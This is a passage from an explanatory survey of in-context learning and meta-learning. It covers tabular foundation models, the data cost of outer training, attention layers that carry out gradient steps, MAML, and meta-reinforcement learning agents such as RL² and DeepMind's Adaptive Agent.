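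Later versions have raised the size limit. *TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs, 2026), a report from the model's developer, describes a version for tables of up to a million rows. On TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, it beat tuned and combined versions of each of the main boosted-tree programs at least 80% of the time. On 13 larger datasets, with up to a million rows, it also did better than trees tuned for eight hours. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes an October 2026 ranking in which another in-context learner is already 50 rating points above TabPFN-3, yet places only 11th of 99 methods.

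Much of this evidence comes from the developers of such models, but *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also found a modest lead for TabPFN, whose mean score on 49 classification datasets was 0.854, against 0.828 for XGBoost. However, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports a tie on medical data.

The scoring method also matters. Chlon and Huang compared XGBoost with TabPFN-v2, an earlier version of TabPFN. They gave both models the same 128 rows from each of two public datasets and tested them on about 4,000 new rows. On the speech sounds dataset, TabPFN-v2 needed 0.61 bits to encode each label and XGBoost needed 0.81. On the spam email dataset, they needed 0.33 and 0.56. TabPFN-v2 needed fewer bits in all three repetitions on both datasets.

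Yet XGBoost's labels were slightly more accurate on the speech sounds, so TabPFN's advantage there came from better probabilities. Code length depends on how well a learner's confidence matches its accuracy, as well as on the accuracy itself. A learner that is right 90% of the time averages 0.47 bits per label if it always states 90% confidence, but 0.68 if it always states 99%. A user who only needs the most likely label would have done slightly better with XGBoost on that dataset.

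### The cost of the outer training

TabPFN needs few rows from a new table partly because it has already seen something like 100 billion artificial ones. Any claim that an inner learner is sample-efficient leaves out this earlier data. To include it, suppose that the outer training uses E examples, that the inner learner then needs a examples for each new task, and that a learner starting from scratch would need b. If people use the inner learner on N tasks, the number of examples per task is

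a + E/N

The outer training has paid for itself once this falls below b, which happens when

N > E / (b − a)

The transformers in the Mastermind study used 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million examples for each kind of task. Suppose, for illustration, that such a transformer needs 20 examples of a new task and SGD needs 120.

| Later tasks (N) | Examples per task, inner learner | Examples per task, from scratch |
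|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,020 | 120 |
| 100,000 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 million | 21 | 120 |

If outer training uses ten million examples and the resulting inner learner is then used on ten million tasks, the training adds an average of one example to the data used for each task. If the learner is used on only a thousand tasks, that average rises to ten thousand, which wastes a great deal of data.

The calculation treats all examples as equally expensive, but they rarely are. A row in a medical table may represent a patient in a trial, while an artificial row costs almost nothing. For TabPFN, computing time is a more sensible unit. One training run took two weeks on eight graphics processors, or 2,688 processor-hours. If TabPFN saves four hours of tuning per table, and an hour on one of these processors costs as much as an hour on the computer that does the tuning, the savings cover the cost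 of the run after 672 tables. Including failed runs and the search for a good design would raise that number. Prior Labs reports more than three million downloads of the software, so TabPFN has very probably passed this point. Compared with untuned boosted trees, TabPFN saves little or no time, and its main benefit is accuracy.

Outer training can also be shortened. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter (2026) invited researchers to compete to train a small version of TabPFN to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible. The record fell from 74 minutes to 55 seconds on one graphics processor, with 22 times fewer artificial tables. But outer training is still large for frontier models such as TabPFN-3, which trained on more than 8 trillion tokens.

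The resources used in outer training don't affect the choice between in-context learning and fine-tuning for a pretrained language model, because both start from the same weights. They matter when someone compares an inner learner with gradient descent from random weights, as in the coin example and the Mastermind study. There the inner learner does better mainly because of its head start from outer training, and giving both learners the same examples of the new task doesn't remove that head start.

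### When inner learners appear and generalize

Training on several tasks does not always produce a general learner. Kirsch and colleagues varied the number of tasks to see what their transformers would learn. They made each task from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random linear transformation and reassigning the ten labels. This let them produce as many tasks as they wanted.

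When trained on few tasks, the network memorized them all, so it gave the right answers from the start and did not improve as it read more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to work out which of its training tasks it was facing, so it improved within a sequence, but only on tasks from training. Improving on new tasks took a large enough network and at least 8,192 training tasks. These networks could learn from pictures of clothing after training only on digits, and did about as well on them as networks trained on clothing.

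The Bayesian account explains the middle stage well. If the outer training contains only 100 tasks, the ideal predictor treats every new sequence as coming from one of them. General learning is harder to explain this way, because it never outperforms that ideal predictor on a finite set of training tasks. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* cites a 2024 study by Raventós and colleagues in which networks trained on sufficiently varied tasks departed from the ideal prediction for those tasks and behaved as if the range of possible tasks were broader. One plausible reason is that a network of limited size can represent a general procedure more easily than thousands of separate tasks.

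The next table compares the accuracy (%) of the general learner and SGD after 99 examples of a new task. Guessing would give 10%.

| Dataset | SGD | Transformer in context |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 70.3 | 73.7 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 50.8 | 62.2 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 37.9 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 14.8 | 19.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.2 | 14.6 |

The transformer learned faster than SGD on all five datasets, four of which were not used in its outer training, but neither learned much on photographs and house numbers. SGD updated the weights as each example arrived instead of training on all 99 for many epochs, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. MAML, which meta-trains the starting weights for gradient descent, did worse than plain SGD on the first three datasets and slightly better on the last two.

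The network's design also mattered. An LSTM trained on the same tasks reached only 25% on MNIST. Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of the memory available for the next prediction limits how well an inner learner performs. A transformer can use stored keys and values for every example it has read, while an LSTM must fit everything into a fixed-size memory.

### When in-context learning fades

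An inner learner can also disappear if the outer training continues. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence showed two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third to label, which was always another drawing of one of the first two. Each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training.

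The network could therefore get the right answer in two ways. It could find the matching character in the context and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or it could remember the character's label from training. To tell these apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. A network that relies on the context then gives the swapped label, and one that relies on memory gives the one it learned in training.

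Early in training, the network followed the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, it gradually switched to memory, until it ignored the swap completely. By then it had labeled each character about 1,600 times, often enough for the weights to store the label. It still used the context, but only to find the remembered label among the two on display and copy it. If that label was missing, it did little better than chance. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning".

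This leaves the question of why in-context learning appeared at all. The researchers found that both strategies use nearly the same second layer, which finds a label in the context and copies it. Only the first layer changes during the switch. In slides about the same work, Singh and colleagues report that a network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve was slow to develop it. The network developed it faster when they gave it the second layer from a network partway through learning the hybrid. Apparently, while the hybrid strategy was slowly developing, it built a second layer that in-context learning could use before the hybrid was fully learned.

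In-context learning disappears because the outer loss rewards accurate predictions whether they come from the context or the weights, and remembered labels become reliable when the same characters keep returning. Kirsch and colleagues made memory much less useful by giving the same digits different labels across thousands of tasks. Singh and colleagues preserved in-context learning another way, by including in the context the exact drawing used in the question. The network then never switched to memory, probably because exact copies are easier to match than two drawings of one character, which left memory with no advantage.

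It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models. The network had two layers and was trained on a fixed set of characters, while ordinary text keeps introducing new names, tables and arguments that a model could not have stored during earlier training. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset is closer to the experiment, because every batch contains the same kind of task. Malu and colleagues fine-tuned translation models on prompts with random examples, and those models also stopped using their context.

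## What the inner learner computes, and how it differs from gradient descent

Outer training rewards a network for learning quickly from its context, but doesn't specify what procedure the network should use. One proposal is that the network runs gradient descent on activations instead of weights. If so, in-context learning would have little advantage over weight updates on the same examples, apart from its head start from outer training. Small networks can learn this way, but they usually use a better procedure than plain gradient descent, and there is only weak evidence that language models run gradient descent in context.

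### A gradient step inside an attention layer

The clearest case for the proposal comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), which shows how to set the weights of one attention layer so that it carries out one step of gradient descent. The layer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and adds up the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query.

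The task is linear regression. Each context token holds an input xᵢ and its answer yᵢ, and the goal is a weight matrix W for which Wx predicts y. With N examples and a learning rate of η, the loss and the gradient step are

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

The attention layer leaves W alone and changes the answers stored in the tokens. Since (W + ΔW)x − y equals Wx − (y − ΔWx), subtracting ΔWx from every answer affects the loss exactly as adding ΔW to the weights would. Each token therefore changes as follows:

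(xⱼ, yⱼ) ← (xⱼ, yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ)

Attention can compute this because ΔWxⱼ is a sum over the examples, with each error Wxᵢ − yᵢ multiplied by the dot product xᵢᵀxⱼ. The keys and queries are the inputs, the values are the errors, and the layer multiplies the sum by η/N.

Suppose the rule is y = 2x, the context holds (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is x = 3. W starts at 0 and η is 0.2. One step of ordinary gradient descent gives ΔW = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 3, but the correct answer is 6.

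The attention layer gets the same result. The question enters as the token (3, 0), so its query is 3. The keys are 1 and 2, and the values are −2 and −4. The sum is (−2 × 1 × 3) + (−4 × 2 × 3) = −30, which becomes −3 after multiplying by 0.1. The network then flips the sign and outputs 3.

The layer also changes the context tokens, leaving only the part of each answer that the first step did not explain. A second layer with the same weights then takes a second step.

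| Layers | Tokens in the context | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1), (2, 2) | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5), (2, 1) | 4.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0.25), (2, 0.5) | 5.25 |

### What small trained networks do

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether networks that can run gradient descent learn to do so. They trained linear-attention networks on random regression tasks with ten inputs and ten examples. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best learning rate for these tasks. After a correction for scale, its weights also matched those the researchers had worked out by hand to perform a gradient step. When the inputs were larger than in training, the predictions of the trained layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way.

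This match cannot distinguish gradient descent from looking up similar examples. If W starts at zero, the prediction after one gradient step is (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢᵀx), a sum of the known answers weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new input x. von Oswald and colleagues point out that the same calculation is a standard smoothing method that involves no gradients. A single linear layer can do little other than this calculation on these tasks.

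Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Plain gradient descent learns slowly along directions in which the inputs vary little, because one learning rate has to suit every direction. The trained networks closely matched a variant that the researchers call GD++, which also shrinks the inputs at each step, most of all along the directions in which they vary most. This makes the variation more equal across directions, so one learning rate suits them better. But the researchers had to tune ten numbers to match a five-layer network, and with that many tuned numbers, GD++ could match more than one procedure. The match was also worse with softmax attention, which standard transformers use.

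Other research suggests an even faster procedure, similar to Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. In the example above, gradient descent halves the error at each step, so eight steps leave 1/256 of it. Newton's method squares the remaining fraction at each step, going from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256 in three steps. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that the layers of trained transformers kept pace with Newton's method, while gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match each further layer. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers can also approximate such methods when the task is to choose between two classes.

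*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Ahn and colleagues for the simplest case, a single linear layer. When outer training reaches its optimum, the layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, meaning that it rescales the gradient differently in different directions. Outer training fits this rescaling to the training tasks, so even an inner learner that runs gradient descent can learn faster than plain gradient descent on the same examples.

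Language models also restrict each token to using only the tokens before it, which this construction does not. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes an analysis in which this restriction turns the construction into gradient descent on one example at a time, with a step size that never shrinks. Such a procedure may never converge to the best solution.

### Do language models do this?

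Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that showing what some transformer can do is no evidence of what pretrained language models do. The small networks trained only on regression problems, while language models train on ordinary text. The hand-built weights also have to change with the number of examples, and more than 99.99% of the entries in some of the matrices are zero, which is far from true of real models. The point about zeros is weaker than it sounds because, as von Oswald and colleagues noted, only certain products of the matrices have to match, and matrices with far fewer zeros can have the same product.

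Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B, using the same one to eight examples for both. Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but the in-context predictions changed with the order. Across ten orderings of eight news examples, they varied more than the predictions of models trained with SGD or Adam, which can depend on order. The ten most probable tokens also overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two in-context runs with different orderings.

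These results count against the idea that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model represented inside the network, which is what the construction proposes. The researchers tried fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, but they could not search all the places where such an inner model might be. Their fine-tuning was also weak. It ran for 200 epochs on at most eight examples, and even with 512 examples it classified only 75% of film reviews correctly as positive or negative.

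Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (ICLR 2026) made a more careful comparison in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave Llama-3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line through the grid of all possible pairs separated the two labels. They used the same examples in the same order for in-context learning and fine-tuning, and tested the model on all 10,000 pairs. Accuracy rose at a similar rate with both methods.

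The mistakes were different, though. In context, the model tended to reuse a label for any pair that shared a number with an example. It also tended to draw the dividing line close to the diagonal, as if the question were which number was larger. Its line was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when the true line was at 60. The fine-tuned model also did better at some angles than others, but it was less biased towards the diagonal.

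When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model continued the pattern and gave every question the same label, even for pairs whose correct label was in the prompt. Fine-tuning presents each example separately, so the model has no such pattern to continue.

The internal representations also differed. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model had sorted the pairs into two tight clusters, one for each label. When it learned in context, the model kept much more information about the individual numbers. Confavreux and colleagues found the same difference in Qwen3-8B, and LoRA loosened the clusters. They suggest that this loss of detail may explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalizes worse from few examples, but they did not test whether one causes the other.

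Confavreux and colleagues conclude that models of this size use expectations from pretraining to infer the task, and do not literally run gradient descent. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because they too compared in-context learning with training the model's own weights, rather than with gradient descent on an inner model. *Beyond the Black Box* still calls the mechanism an open question.

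Gradient descent also seems an odd description of what a model does with many ordinary prompts. When a prompt lists countries with their capitals, the model has already learned the capitals, so there is nothing to fit. *Learning without training* (2025) notes that most work on this question in standard transformers has used prompts made of input–output pairs. That work tells us little about how a model reverses an invented fact in its context.

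### Learned starting weights and learned update rules

Some inner loops run gradient descent by design. In MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, outer training chooses only the starting weights θ. Ordinary gradient descent then adapts them to each new task. The outer loop looks for the θ that minimises

Σⱼ L( D′ⱼ, θ − α∇L(Dⱼ, θ) )

where Dⱼ is a small training set for task j, D′ⱼ is a test set for the same task and α is the learning rate. It favours starting weights from which one step on a few examples leads to good predictions on others.

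In a memory-based learner, such as a meta-trained transformer or LSTM, outer training determines the entire rule for learning from the examples, and that rule need not resemble gradient descent.

MAML is less restricted than it seems, because the starting weights can change how gradient descent behaves. Suppose a network predicts uvx, where u starts at 0, and it takes one step with α = 0.1 on the example x = 1, y = 2. With half the squared error as the loss, u becomes 0.2v and v stays the same, so the slope uv becomes 0.2v². The correct slope is 2. The step gives a slope of only 0.2 if v starts at 1, but exactly 2 if v starts at √10, so the starting value of v works as a learned learning rate.

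Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, proved a more general result. With suitable starting weights, a deep enough network that takes a single gradient step can approximate any continuous rule for turning a set of examples and a question into an answer, provided the rule doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Each label must also be recoverable from the gradient of the loss. This is true for squared error and cross-entropy but not for absolute error, whose gradient shows only whether the prediction was too high or too low.

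The proof relies on depth. A gradient step on one example can change each weight matrix only by the product of two vectors, but if the network multiplies N matrices, their product can change in N independent ways. Finn and Levine use these changes to store a complete record of the examples in the weights. The inputs enter through the forward pass and the labels through the gradient. The last layers can then compute any answer from that record.

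The theorem does not establish whether outer training would find such weights, how many tasks it would need, or how large the network would have to be. Finn and Levine call their proof inefficient. In its simplest version, the network needs a separate layer for every combination of training input and test input. That means 100 layers if each input is one number with ten possible values, and 10²⁰ layers if each input is ten such numbers.

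Still, the result shows that gradient descent is not inherently slow, since one step from the right starting weights can match any learner that ignores the order of its examples. Language models are usually fine-tuned from weights that were not trained to learn this quickly. Pretraining directly optimizes how well the model predicts from context, but not how easily it can be fine-tuned. This could be part of why in-context learning often works better with few examples.

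Finn and Levine also compared MAML with two memory-based learners, SNAIL and MetaNet. The tasks were fitting a sine wave from five points and recognising handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. All three methods did about equally well on tasks like those in training. MAML did better on waves with larger amplitudes or different phases than those in training, and on stretched or slanted characters.

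MAML also kept improving when it took more gradient steps than the five per task used in outer training, especially on unfamiliar waves. On the characters, it took 100 steps without losing accuracy, while a network with random starting weights memorised its 20 examples and did badly on new ones.

In the image experiments by Kirsch and colleagues, by contrast, the in-context transformer beat MAML on most of the datasets. Those learners received 99 examples instead of one or five, and the transformer had trained on a much wider range of tasks. On this evidence, neither approach learns faster in general. But a learned update rule seems to need varied outer training before it works on unfamiliar tasks, whereas gradient descent keeps reducing the error on whatever examples it gets.

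### Learning everything at once

Two learners can reach the same accuracy even if they learn the parts of a task in different orders. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) compares networks trained from scratch on one task with LSTMs already trained on many similar tasks.

The first experiment used linear rules, which can be split into independent components of different strengths. A two-layer network trained with SGD learned the strong components first and the weak ones later. The LSTM needed about a thousandth as many examples and learned all the components at nearly the same time. The second experiment used sums of five sine waves with different frequencies. In the third, the learner had to discover by trial and error which of five actions earned a reward in each of five situations. The table shows how many times longer the harder part took to learn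 than the easier one.

| Harder part, compared with easier part | Trained from scratch | Meta-trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Component 50 times weaker | 9 | 1.05 |
| Fifth frequency, compared with first | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Last situation learned, compared with first | 400 | 4.3 |

In the third experiment, the network trained from scratch kept applying what it had learned in one situation to the others, so it stopped trying the actions it needed in those other situations. Using a separate network for each situation reduced the factor of 400 to about 2. The LSTM had learned in outer training that the situations were independent.

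In the first two experiments, an LSTM trained from scratch on one task also learned in stages, so the network's design did not explain the difference. The ideal Bayesian learner for the same tasks learned everything at about the same time, as the meta-trained LSTM did. This fits the account of meta-training as approximate Bayesian prediction.

However, the linear experiment does not rule out gradient descent as the inner procedure. When inputs vary equally in every direction, as they did here, gradient descent on a single weight matrix starting at zero also learns all the components at the same relative rate. The network trained from scratch learned in stages because it multiplies two matrices. The LSTM could have been taking gradient steps on a one-layer model, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues.

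The LSTM's speed also depended on how well its outer training matched the new data. It never fully learned components that were stronger than almost all those in its outer training. When outer training included only the three highest frequencies, it didn't learn the other two at all, even though the new data contained them. A network trained from scratch would have learned those two first.

### Composition, example order and retention

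Learning from context and learning by weight updates can also happen in the same network at the same time. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, studied how the two interact, using tasks from psychology. In one task, coloured animals are placed on a grid, where the colour determines the horizontal position and the kind of animal determines the vertical one. The learner sees 9 of the 25 combinations, one full row and one full column, and has to work out the other 16. For example, if it knows where the blue animals and the alligators are, it can infer the position of a blue alligator.

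A transformer that started from random weights and learned only by weight updates could memorise the nine examples but failed on the other 16. A transformer meta-trained on similar tasks got nearly all 16 right with its weights fixed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning method, because only the second transformer had already trained on other tasks.

The best order of examples also differed. Weight updates worked better when the examples were shuffled, because learning the column after the row made the network forget the row. In context, the meta-trained transformer did better when the row and column came separately. People did too. With separate groups, 47 of 58 worked out the rule, compared with 36 of 60 with shuffled examples.

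The transformer did better with grouped examples because its outer training had presented examples in groups. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did better with grouped examples, without any special training, and they inferred many of the missing positions from nine examples in context. Russin and colleagues did not fine-tune these two models, so the experiment does not show how well weight updates would have worked from the same pretrained weights.

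When the researchers rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates, both language models did badly at learning the task in context, and the meta-trained transformer failed. The transformer's mistakes produced large losses, so it learned the nine examples through weight updates instead, and shuffled order again worked better.

Conversely, success in context leaves little for weight updates to learn. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. That size is 0.01 if the context raises p to 99%, but 0.8, or 80 times larger, if the context doesn't help and p is 20%.

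Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly blocking the transformer's attention to some of the examples during training. It generalized worse from its context, learned more slowly and made more errors. But when they removed the context altogether, it retained more of what it had learned.

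## Adapting within an episode in reinforcement learning

The learners described so far received examples with the right answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives only a reward, a number that measures how well it did, so it has to gather its own data. It must balance exploring (trying actions to find out what rewards they bring) with exploiting (repeating the actions that have brought the highest rewards). Ordinary reinforcement learning does this by changing the network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. But a network trained this way on many tasks can learn to explore and exploit in a new task while its weights stay fixed.

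### A two-armed bandit

A two-armed bandit is a game modelled on slot machines, in which each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability unknown to the player and otherwise pays 0. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small LSTM on bandits whose two probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1. Each episode was 100 pulls on the same bandit. Before each pull, the network received the last arm it had chosen, the last reward and the number of the pull, and its memory carried over between pulls. At the start of each episode, the researchers cleared the memory and drew a new bandit.

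The outer loop adjusted the weights θ to increase the total reward over the episode, averaged over bandits (in practice with a discount on later rewards):

J(θ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀ ]

The better arm changes from episode to episode, so the weights have to store a rule for choosing an arm based on the results of the pulls so far. If an arm has paid out k times in n pulls, the ideal estimate of its chance of paying out is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the formula from the earlier yes-or-no example. The table shows five pulls by an ideal player.

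| Pull | What enters memory | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A paid 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | A |
| 2 | A paid 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | B |
| 3 | B paid 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | B |
| 4 | B paid 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | B |
| 5 | B paid 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | B |

After the second pull, the estimates are equal, but the player has never tried B and will learn more from pulling it. As with the coins, the player needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each arm.

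Exploring can be worthwhile even when it lowers the expected payout of the next pull. Suppose the player knows that A pays 60% of the time and has never tried B, whose expected payout is 50%. With three pulls left, staying with A earns 1.80 on average, and the best plan that starts with B earns 1.78. With four pulls left, staying with A earns 2.40 and starting with B earns 2.43, because enough pulls remain to benefit from what the first pull of B reveals. Training on the total reward therefore favours exploration early in an episode, and including the pull number in the network's input helps it learn when to stop exploring.

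After 20,000 training episodes, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on new bandits. It lost less reward than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard hand-designed methods, but more than the Gittins index, which is close to the best possible strategy. When the researchers withheld the last reward from the input, the network did no better than chance. The results are averages over the best 5 of 100 training runs with different settings, so a typical run would have done worse.

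The inner learner can also exploit patterns that standard methods ignore. In another game, an episode had five pulls and eleven arms. Nine arms paid 1, one paid 5, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount revealing which arm paid 5. The trained network pulled the informative arm first and the best arm four times after that, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other ten arms one at a time until the best was found would earn 11 on average. But networks that specialised by training on two-armed bandits with linked payouts did worse than others when the arms were independent.

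### RL² and the limits of the outer loop

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) developed the same idea in *RL²* without tying it to a particular game. Their network learned to solve bandit problems, small random worlds with 10 states and 5 actions, and mazes seen in first person.

On bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, well below the Gittins index's 463.7. The ranking also reversed in the random worlds. After 10 attempts at the same world, the network had earned a total of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. After 100 attempts, the network had earned 1,913.7, compared with 1,973.9 for the best hand-designed method.

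The researchers traced the shortfall on the largest bandits to the outer loop. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it matched the index on new bandits. The network could therefore represent a better inner learner than reinforcement learning had found.

In training, the network had two attempts at each maze. On small mazes, its successful routes shortened from 52 steps in the first attempt to 39 in the second. They did not get shorter over three more attempts, and sometimes the network forgot where the target was and started exploring again.

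### Imitating a learning algorithm

Both of these studies compared the inner learner mainly with hand-designed methods. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, compared one with the gradient-based algorithm that had produced its training data. They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning from scratch on thousands of separate tasks and saved the whole history of each run, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilful ones. Then they trained a transformer to predict every action from the history before it, by minimising

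L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

where aₜ is the action, oₜ is what the agent currently observes and hₜ₋₁ is the history of observations, actions and rewards. Because the actions in a history keep improving, the transformer can predict them well only if it continues the improvement. On a new task, it fills its context with its own attempts and gets better without any change to its weights. A transformer trained only on the actions of experts mostly failed to learn in this way.

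The transformer learned from fewer steps than the source algorithm on all four tasks. In one, the agent had 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a grid of 81 squares. The others were two versions of finding a goal in a dark room, and finding a hidden platform in a three-dimensional water maze. Laskin and colleagues show learning curves but don't give a ratio, so it is hard to say how many fewer steps the transformer needed. The source algorithm ended with slightly higher performance.

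The gain in data efficiency depends heavily on how the researchers prepared the histories. In the main experiments, the source algorithm ran many copies of the agent in parallel, 100 in the grid tasks and 16 in the maze, and learned from all of them. Each saved history covered only one copy, so in the grid tasks it could show progress between consecutive attempts that had actually taken about 100 attempts. Laskin and colleagues call the gain a byproduct of turning many parallel streams into one.

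They also tested a source algorithm with a single copy, on the key-and-door task only. It made 2,000 attempts at each of 2,048 tasks, and the transformer trained on every tenth attempt. The transformer again learned faster than the source. Leaving out nine attempts in ten makes a history improve ten times as fast per attempt, so the faster pace came from the editing. But the transformer still sustained a faster pace on new tasks, using only its own attempts. It had the advantage of training on about two thousand similar tasks, while the source algorithm started each one from scratch. The result shows that an in-context learner can need less data than the algorithm it imitates, but it does not show that imitating unedited histories would be enough to achieve this.

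The number of training tasks mattered too. On the key-and-door task, transformers trained on 18 or fewer tasks did not learn new ones in context at all. Those trained on 1,212 or more did best.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) applied the approach of RL² at a far larger scale. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent sees a three-dimensional world through a first-person camera and has to discover rules by experiment. In one task, it must create a black cube by bringing together the right pair of objects, then hold it. Bringing the wrong pair together destroys objects it needs. The world resets after each attempt of 10 to 40 seconds, but the agent keeps its memory.

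The agent improved with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, with the largest gain between the first and second attempts. The researchers also compared it with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks, after the people had practised on 23 others. The agent's scores rose at least as steeply as theirs, especially over the first few attempts. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable because the people reported lag. People could solve a few tasks that the agent could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which its training rarely required.

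DeepMind scaled all the scores against a copy of the agent fine-tuned on the test tasks. On the black cube task, the agent with fixed weights came close to this copy's score after eight attempts. The two agents were not given the same data, because DeepMind used fine-tuning only to estimate the highest possible reward.

An agent trained on one to six attempts per task stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Raising the training maximum to 24 attempts and lengthening the agent's memory let it keep improving for more than half an hour.

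The fast adaptation of all four systems came after much longer outer training.

| System | Outer training | Adaptation to a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, two-armed bandit | 2 million pulls | Within 100 pulls |
| Duan and colleagues, bandits | Up to 250 million pulls | 10 to 500 pulls |
| Laskin and colleagues, key and door, single copy | 205 million steps by the source algorithm | Fewer steps than the source, no ratio given |
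| *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* | 125 billion steps, including 25 billion for a smaller teacher network | Up to 13 attempts, or 3,900 steps |

The figure for Duan and colleagues is based on reading their batch size of 250,000 as a count of single pulls. The figure for Wang and colleagues covers one of their 100 training runs. The Adaptive Agent trained for five weeks on 64 Google TPU chips and was still improving at the end. Its 125 billion steps amount to 130 to 530 years of play, depending on whether a step is one frame or one decision. As with TabPFN, this much training is worthwhile only if people use the inner learner on enough tasks.

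### Why the outer loop would produce a second learner

AI safety researchers have debated why an algorithm that already learns from rewards would produce another learner inside the network. One suggestion is that sparse rewards may slow the outer loop's learning, so a network does better if it generates its own, more frequent feedback. The evidence for this is weak. Inner learners appear even on bandits, which give a reward after every pull, and sparse rewards also make it harder for the outer loop to find an inner learner. To do well with sparse rewards, for example, the Adaptive Agent needed an automatic curriculum that kept choosing tasks of suitable difficulty.

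Another suggestion is that the outer learning rate is too low, or cannot adjust to the situation. Wang and colleagues have direct evidence that an inner learner can adjust its rate. They trained a network on bandits whose payouts changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others, without telling it which kind it was in. When they modeled its choices with a simple learning rule, the learning rate that fitted best was higher in the fast-changing episodes. The network also lost less reward than the same rule with the best fixed rate.

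A more general explanation is that gradient updates are a poor way to keep track of facts within an episode. A bandit player has to update a few counts after every pull. Activations can change directly from one set of counts to the next, whereas a gradient step changes many shared weights slightly, and there may be no short path through the weights between the two sets. Slow timing alone may not explain the inner learner, because the outer algorithm is free to update after every pull. The best explanation of the bandit results seems to be that the bandits also change between episodes. A weight change that favours arm A helps in one episode and hurts in the next, so such changes tend to cancel out, while changes that improve the use of memory help in every episode.

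Sceptics reply that there is little to explain, because any good player's actions depend on what it observes. A network that plays bandits responds to the payouts, just as a network that plays Pong responds to the ball. On this view, exploring first and exploiting later is simply the best policy for the game, and calling it a learning algorithm adds nothing.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as learning. A model that expects rain tomorrow because it rained today has only picked up a regularity. If it must also work out from recent days whether rain comes in long spells, alternates with sun or follows some other pattern, it starts to resemble a general learner. There may be no sharp line between the two. The label matters little for sample efficiency, but a narrow regularity will help less on an unfamiliar task.

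The inner procedure can also be a different kind of algorithm from the outer one. In another game used by Wang and colleagues, each of two choices usually led to its own room but sometimes to the other one, and one room gave rewards far more often. When a choice led to the less likely room and a reward followed, the network tended to switch to the choice that usually led there. A player who repeats rewarded choices would not switch. The outer algorithm reinforced rewarded choices, yet the network behaved as if it planned with a model of the game. Wang and colleagues caution that other explanations would fit the same behaviour.

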